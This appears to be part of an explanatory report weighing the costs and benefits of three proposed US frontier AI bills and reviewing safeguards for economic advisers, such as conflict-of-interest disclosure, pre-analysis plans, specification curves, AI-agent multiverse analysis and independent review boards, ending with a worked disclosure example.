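*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | What an assessment would mainly turn on |
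|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | How often the regulator would block a model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model is released | Length of the delay, and how much danger arises before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Cost of slower progress, and whether the measures start in time |

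Developers already carry out evaluations and obey state laws, so the testing and paperwork that each bill adds would probably cost them little. The main costs are likely to come from delay. By the break-even figures above, a few billion dollars of evaluations would need to remove very little risk to break even, while a month's delay to AI as a whole would need to remove a good deal more. A month's delay to one company's model would cost far less, because customers could use another.

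Estimates of the benefits depend heavily on where the analyst thinks the danger comes from. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, could stop a company from selling a model that helps people make weapons. It does less about the danger in Gan's scenario, which builds up while the company uses its own models for research. An adviser who worries mostly about misuse and one who worries mostly about loss of control could assess the same bill very differently, even if both weighed every life equally.

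Damages under the SAFE AI Act's liability provision move money from a company to its victims, so an analyst should not count the payments themselves as a cost to the country. The provision's benefit is that companies take more care. That should work for accidents of the size Jackson describes, but no company expects to pay in full for a disaster that would bankrupt it, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

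Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, as long as Gan's whole period of danger. If that period began the day the act passed, it would end just as those measures took effect. In Jones's baseline the danger arrives after ten years, so an 18-month delay would lose little of the benefit. Advisers who expect rapid progress have the most reason to want the act, but also the most reason to doubt that this version would take effect in time.

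### Whether cost-benefit duties would help or block such rules

Executive Order 12866 binds agencies, so Congress could pass any of these bills without a cost-benefit analysis. The new regulator would then have to do one when it wrote detailed rules with large effects on the economy. Shulman and Thornley point out that courts have struck down rules whose agencies paid too little attention to costs and benefits, and that the Supreme Court indicated in 2015 that costs may not significantly exceed benefits. Opponents of an AI rule could therefore challenge its analysis both during White House review and in court.

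Shulman and Thornley expect cost-benefit analysis to help, because so many measures against catastrophe would pass it. That is plausible for evaluations and inspections, which cost little compared with the lives at stake. It is less certain for limits on the pace of development, because a long delay could cost more than any benefit an agency could defend.

Much would depend on whether reviewers accept probabilities based on judgment. If they do, an agency can publish several forecasts with the break-even point for each. If they insist on observed frequencies, the agency must leave the main benefit blank, as EPA now does with the monetary value of cleaner air. A limit on the total cost of new rules that ignores their benefits, like the one the first Trump administration imposed, would be a greater obstacle, because no estimate of lives saved could help a rule meet it. Congress could remove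 some of the difficulty by stating in the law that the regulator may rely on expert forecasts and how much weight it should give the people who would be alive to benefit.

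## Disclosure and other safeguards for advisers

The experts whose forecasts regulators rely on have moral commitments, policy preferences and sometimes financial interests. The usual safeguard is disclosure, which lets advisers keep their interests as long as readers know about them. Other safeguards limit what an adviser can do with the analysis, or let someone else check it.

### What economists have to disclose

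The American Economic Association (AEA) publishes several of the field's leading journals. The principles that the AEA (2012) adopted in January of that year are nearly the same as today's. Under the AEA's *Disclosure Policy*, the author of a submitted article must report:

- who paid for the research
- every interested party that has given the author $10,000 or more over the past three years, counting help in kind such as access to data
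- any paid or unpaid post as an officer or board member of an organisation whose goals relate to the article
- the same facts about close relatives and partners
- whether anyone had the right to review the article before it circulated.

An interested party is any person or organisation with a financial, ideological or political stake in the subject. If an author hides something relevant, the journal can reverse its acceptance or post a notice of the violation.

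The American Economic Association's (AEA) disclosure rules cover the moral commitments of economists' funders but not of the economists themselves. In the AEA's *Disclosure Examples*, an author writing about tax rates must disclose money from a foundation with a pro-market ideology, even if the foundation did not pay for that article, but an author writing about family planning need not mention their religious beliefs. Under these rules, Irving Fisher would have had to report that he was president of a committee lobbying for Prohibition, but not that he thought alcohol was a poison.

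There are good reasons to limit disclosure rules to pay and positions such as board seats. An editor can check a payment but not a belief, and authors with unpopular beliefs might conceal them if they had to declare them. But the rules don't apply to an economist who has campaigned against AI regulation for years without pay or a board seat.

The AEA's disclosure rules also bind only authors in its own journals. The association urges members to follow them in newspaper articles and in testimony to legislators, where much of the advice on AI rules appears, but it does not enforce them there. The Tobacco Institute used both newspaper articles and legislative testimony to present its economists' work.

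### How readers react to an author's politics

In *Most economists welcome ideological openness*, Klein describes a postal survey of American economics professors in March 2010. Klein and three colleagues told respondents that the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Frank Graham had wanted their peers to disclose their ideology when writing about major social issues. They then asked how respondents felt when an economist did so. Of the 299 who replied, 63% welcomed it, 20% were indifferent, 10% disliked it and 6% were unsure, according to Inside Higher Ed.

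The researchers had expected most economists to dislike disclosure. Those who welcomed it mostly said that it warns readers of possible bias, helps them see how the author views the matter and makes debate more candid. The main objection was that ideology is best kept separate from the subject.

Only 15.2% of the professors replied, and mentioning Myrdal may have nudged some of them towards approval. But the survey covered many other topics, so it probably did not attract only people with strong views on disclosure, and the respondents' party affiliations resembled those of economists in general. A larger limitation is that respondents were judging other people's disclosures, and Klein and colleagues suspected that most economists would leave such a statement out of their own journal submissions for fear that editors would disapprove.

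Readers tend to trust a study less when they learn of its author's interests. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) gave academic economists and 1,500 members of the American public short descriptions of studies and asked how much they believed the results. The researchers then disclosed an interest of each author's and asked how it changed the respondents' trust. One study, on abortion access and women's earnings, was by a member of a political party who had given its candidates more than $10,000.

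| What readers learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author belongs to a political party and funds its candidates | −17% |
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| A company supplied the data and may review the results | −52% |
| A company supplied the data and gave up the right to review | +12% |

The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Readers answered in words, which Barrios and colleagues converted into numbers, counting "somewhat" as 20% and "seriously" as 50%. When they had a language model do the conversion, the figures were 50% and 75%.

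A fee a hundred times larger reduced trust by only seven more points. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning, in which people drift towards the answer they want, better than the idea that researchers sell their results. People can reason this way without being paid, yet authors' politics reduced readers' trust less than the smaller fee did. The size of that reduction also varied with whether the reader and the author supported the same party. If an adviser discloses a view on AI regulation, opponents may therefore dismiss the work and allies may stop checking it, when both should be examining the same doubtful assumptions.

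### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change the advice. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment with 147 students, described in full in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins that they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Others, the advisers, examined each jar closely and sent the estimators a written suggestion. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses.

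The researchers assigned the pairs to three conditions. In one, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was too high, and estimators knew this in only one of them. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
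|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more, which was not enough to offset the increase. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel it is fair to mislead someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing.

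The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant, while the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The jars were also a flawed test because students tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off.

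A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an incentive to push prices up suggested $236,137 when they kept the incentive secret and $255,394 when they had to write it out by hand for the estimator. The experiment later appeared in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore 2011).

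Sunita Sah repeated the experiment in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advisers exaggerate more. As in the original, she found little sign that disclosure led recipients to discount the advice more or make worse estimates. When she combined the two studies, however, recipients earned less with disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to the people they advise.

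Other experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which disclosure could reduce trust in the advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to help the adviser. But *Nothing to Declare* describes three experiments in which disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

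Evidence from medicine is also mixed. According to studies that *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises, a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A 2012 federal law hardly changed the average payment from drug companies to doctors, but it led the companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors.

None of these experiments tested moral commitments. An economist would find it harder to give up the belief that liberty comes first than to turn down a consulting fee, so disclosure is less likely to have the benefit found in *Nothing to Declare*, where it led advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. Moral licensing might apply, since an adviser who has announced support for strict rules may feel freer to choose a high estimate of the danger.

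Warning readers that a number may be biased does little if they have no other number to use. In an unpublished experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students about facts such as the population of the United States and gave them suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some students were told that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers in that direction. The suggestions still moved their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An adviser who writes "I support this rule" beside an estimate should also give the estimate that an opponent would use.

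### Who advises on AI rules

AI companies employ some of the economists best qualified to assess AI rules. *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that OpenAI hired Ronnie Chatterji of Duke University as chief economist, Anthropic hired Anton Korinek, and Google DeepMind hired Alex Imas. Total pay for senior researchers at AI companies can reach $925,000 a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review that he hopes the companies do not want economists only to promote their views or amplify the hype.

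Readers can usually see an author's full-time job from the employer's name on the article, but part-time links are easier to miss. OpenAI's economists in residence, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, work for the company part-time and are named on its website. In 2026 OpenAI also launched a programme to support independent outside research, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. Under the AEA's rules, a professor who took part in such a programme would have to disclose substantial payments, any data the company supplied and any right it had to review the results.

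A disclosure statement would not reveal which studies a company chose not to publish. This was the issue in a 2025 dispute over OpenAI's economic research. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the economic research team, left that September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises a report in WIRED, Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Unnamed sources told WIRED that at least one other member of the team had left, and that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms.

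OpenAI rejected the criticism. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team rigorously analyzes both the benefits and the disruption that AI may cause. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but, as a company putting AI into the world, should also build solutions. Outsiders would need a list of the studies the team began but did not release to judge between the two accounts, because the published articles could all be accurate and still be one-sided as a collection.

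In The Indian Express' *‘India is poised to lead global AI adoption’*, Chatterji advises avoiding hype by looking at the data. That is sensible, but AI companies own the most detailed data on how people use AI and decide what to collect and release.

Industry also pays for advice through institutes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose centre published Mueller's €31 billion estimate, takes money from technology companies and names its supporters on its website. The US Chamber of Commerce does not publish what each member contributes.

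Donors who worry about AI risk also fund research. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has paid for much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI, including some at RAND, and publishes a database of its grants. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a donor concerned about AI risk can also have financial ties to an AI company.

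Gaps in disclosure rules help advisers on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. An author who names an institute as their employer may satisfy a journal's disclosure rule without naming the institute's donors. Witnesses before committees of the US House of Representatives must disclose related federal grants, payments from foreign governments and positions of responsibility in organisations with an interest in the subject, but they need not list the companies or foundations that support their employer.

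### Choosing the method before seeing the result

A researcher can limit their own freedom by writing a pre-analysis plan, which fixes the data, outcome and statistical model before any results exist. Some of the best evidence for this comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers began registering their main outcome in advance, 17 reported a significant benefit. Only two of the 25 published later did. Better routine care may explain part of the fall, because it leaves less for a new drug to improve.

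In economics, Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined about 16,000 test results from randomised experiments. Registering a study did not by itself reduce signs that researchers had searched for significant results, but registering it with a detailed plan did. A vague plan leaves room for choices that can change the results. In a study by Miao and colleagues, AI agents still reached different results when only the main measures were fixed.

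Assessors of AI rules mostly make forecasts, so a standard plan does not fit their work exactly. They can still write down the baseline, the legal definition of a covered firm and the source for each number before calculating the total, and give the client a dated copy. This makes it harder to adjust a number after seeing an unwelcome result, but it does not prevent a biased choice at the start. Fisher, for example, could have registered his assumptions about drinking in advance and still reported $6 billion.

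### Specification curves

A specification curve shows the results of many analyses instead of one. The researcher lists every defensible way to make each analytical choice, runs all the valid combinations and sorts the estimates from lowest to highest. A chart beneath the curve marks the choices behind each estimate, so readers can see which choices raise or lower it.

Until recently this took too much work for most advisers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) divided the work among AI agents. One agent listed the possible choices for a published article, another rejected invalid options before seeing any estimates, a third ran the rest, and a fourth checked the code. Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten articles from the files of a leading management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each.

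The original calculations could be reproduced in all ten cases. For the main result of six articles, more than 90% of the valid specifications had the same sign as the published estimate, but only two articles also had a main result that stayed statistically significant in more than half the specifications. Five articles claimed that a result was robust when their own data did not support the claim.

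These verdicts depend on which options the agents considered valid, and readers cannot easily dispute a particular verdict because Gao and Xiao withheld the articles' titles to protect the authors. In a pilot study, 150 agents also tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had. Whether the agents measured trading volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variation in their estimates of how fast it had grown. Written reviews by other AI systems barely changed the spread of results. Showing the agents five highly rated reports narrowed it sharply, but largely because they imitated the reports, so agreement among agents is weak evidence that they are right.

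People can also misread a curve by treating each estimate as fresh evidence. Suppose 100 analysts study one dataset, and each gets an estimate with a standard error of 0.15. Standard methods for combining separate studies would divide this by the square root of 100 and report 0.015. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, point out that the analysts have added no data, so the combined error should stay near 0.15. If the analysts' methods also produce real differences between their estimates, the formula is

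combined standard error = √(s² + τ²/K)

Here s is the standard error of one analysis, τ is the spread that comes from the analysts' choices and K is the number of analyses. More analyses shrink the second term but not the first. An adviser who runs an AI agent 100 times learns how much the choice of method affects the result, but the estimate does not become ten times as precise.

### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

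A reader who sees only one estimate may want to know how unusual it is among the estimates the adviser could have reported. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, or multiverse value, as a measure of this:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 1,000 defensible analyses exist and 20 give a result at least as high as the adviser's, the m-value is 2 × 20/1,000, or 0.04. A small m-value means few other defensible analyses would have given such an extreme answer. The p-value instead takes the chosen analysis as given and measures how unusual the data would be if there were no effect.

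Nobody can list every defensible analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap.

1. AI agents analyse the data under opposing instructions, and others do so with no stated view.
2. The agents log every model they try, including those they do not report.
3. Another AI system removes analyses with major errors.
4. The researchers compare the reported result with all the analyses that remain.

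For the question of immigration and support for welfare, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 results from the human teams. If those teams had in effect picked their analyses at random from the agents' collection, 5% of the results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and 40% among the statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

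Some human results may also look extreme because the agents explored too little. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. An unusual analysis can be the best one if it corrects a fault that the others share, and a result can have a high m-value because every agent made the same mistake. Rebuilding the collection with another company's AI system left 93% of the verdicts at the 0.05 threshold unchanged, which suggests that the measure is stable but not that it is right.

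The test also used an existing survey, and an assessment of a proposed AI rule often has no such dataset. Agents could recalculate the assessment under many combinations of baseline, coverage and risk, and the same formula would apply, but the result would depend on which combinations they thought plausible.

### Opponents working together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree in advance on how to interpret the results. If Borjas and Breznau had agreed with Auspurg and Brüderl on how to code academic disciplines before running the regression, they might have avoided the quarrel over the four missing teams.

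The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried a version of this on AI risk in 2023. It brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and asked them to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions the participants found to close only about 5% of the gap.

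The project failed to produce agreement, but it helped locate the disagreement. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population and very low wellbeing. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive, which is a prior belief, so an adviser on AI rules could present results for early and late dates. The institute had chosen participants because they disagreed, so a panel of ordinary advisers might be easier to reconcile.

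### Independent review boards

Governments can also have outsiders check an assessment before ministers treat it as final. In the EU, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which includes Commission officials and outside experts, reviews the Commission's impact assessments. The board gave the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020, then approved it in March 2021 after the Commission had substantially revised it.

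The board's objections led to changes, but its approval did not prevent the dispute with Mueller over coverage a few months later. The board also depends on the Commission to produce an assessment, and the Commission did not carry out a full one for its November 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's high-risk requirements.

The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee publishes its opinions and can embarrass a government, but it cannot block legislation. In November 2024 it rated the government's impact assessment of the Employment Rights Bill "not fit for purpose". Parliament passed the bill a year later. There is little evidence on whether review bodies like this one make forecasts more accurate, because nobody has compared similar assessments with and without review.

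A board can check that the analyst used the same baseline for costs and benefits, which would have caught the Californian agency's treatment of cybersecurity audits. It is less helpful with moral commitments that its members share with the analyst, and a government that appoints the members can choose people who share the government's commitments.

### Predictions with a date

An adviser can also state in advance what should happen if the analysis is right, and when to check. A prediction such as "the average covered firm will spend less than $30,000 in the first year" can be proved wrong, unlike "compliance will be expensive." In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, researchers scored thousands of such testable predictions and found that some people stayed accurate from one year to the next. Most of the questions covered a year or less, so the tournaments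 provide little evidence about forecasts for 2050.

The review needs a budget, as well as data collected before the rule takes effect, such as the hours a sample of businesses already spend on similar work. An outsider should conduct it, because an adviser whose reputation depends on a forecast will be tempted to explain away a bad result, as Fisher did with the failures of Prohibition.

### A worked disclosure

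Suppose that a government proposes to require the regulator's approval before a developer releases a frontier AI model, and an economist assesses the rule. The rule, the economist and all the figures are invented. The economist begins with a statement:

- Moral commitment: preventing large losses of life matters more than releasing products sooner. Every death counts the same, whether people die singly or together.
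- Policy preference: I want the rule adopted, and signed a public letter supporting it.
- Prior belief: I think a disaster caused by AI is more likely than most economists do.
- Financial interest: a foundation that funds work on AI risk paid me $60,000 for this assessment. It read a draft but could not require changes.

An opponent of the rule would use the same form, perhaps with a commitment to liberty and a fee from an AI company.

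The economist expects the rule to cover 20 releases a year. Full testing costs $20 million per release, and developers would do half of it anyway, so the rule adds $200 million a year. Approval delays each release by a month, which costs customers and developers $50 million per release, or $1 billion in all. The regulator spends another $100 million, so the total cost is $1.3 billion a year.

The economist estimates that, without the rule, there is a 2% chance each year of a disaster that kills 20,000 people in the country. The rule halves that risk, preventing 200 expected deaths a year. Preventing them is worth $2 billion at $10 million per death, and the net benefit is $700 million.

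Next, the economist asks a colleague who opposes the rule to supply the figures in the third column. Each row changes only one choice.

| Contested choice | Value used | Opponent's value | Net benefit with opponent's value | Advice changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases covered each year | 20 | 40 | −$0.5bn | 32 |
| Testing that developers would do anyway | 50% | 25% | +$0.6bn | Never |
| Delay per release | 1 month | 3 months | −$1.3bn | 1.7 months |
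| Yearly chance of disaster without the rule | 2% | 0.5% | −$0.8bn | 1.3% |
| Share of that risk the rule removes | 50% | 20% | −$0.5bn | 33% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10m | $8m | +$0.3bn | $6.5m |

Using all of the opponent's values at once makes the rule lose about $6.5 billion a year. In this example, four of the five factual disagreements change the advice, but the moral disagreement over the value of a life does not. A reader who saw only the economist's statement of commitments would not know this. An adviser working alone may fill in the opponent's column with weak alternatives.

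The economist should also disclose choices that make the rule look less beneficial. Here the benefits leave out deaths prevented abroad. If a disaster killed as many people in other countries as at home, and the government counted them equally, the net benefit would rise to $2.7 billion.

Records could eventually show how many releases the rule covers, how much testing developers already do and how long approval takes. Estimates of the chance of a disaster, and of the share of that risk the rule removes, depend on untested expert judgment. Applying the usual value of a statistical life to a disaster is a moral choice.

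Support for the parts of the disclosure form is uneven. Experiments show that readers respond to a declared payment, but also that declaring one can make advisers exaggerate. The case for declaring moral commitments rests on Myrdal's argument and on economists' stated wish to know them. Leamer's argument supports including the table, as does evidence that hidden choices can reverse statistical results. No experiment has shown that officials make better decisions when they receive one.

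Finally, the economist predicts that approvals will take one month on average in the rule's first two years, and asks the government's auditors to check this against the regulator's records afterward. If approvals take two months and the other figures hold, the rule will lose $300 million a year by the economist's own method.
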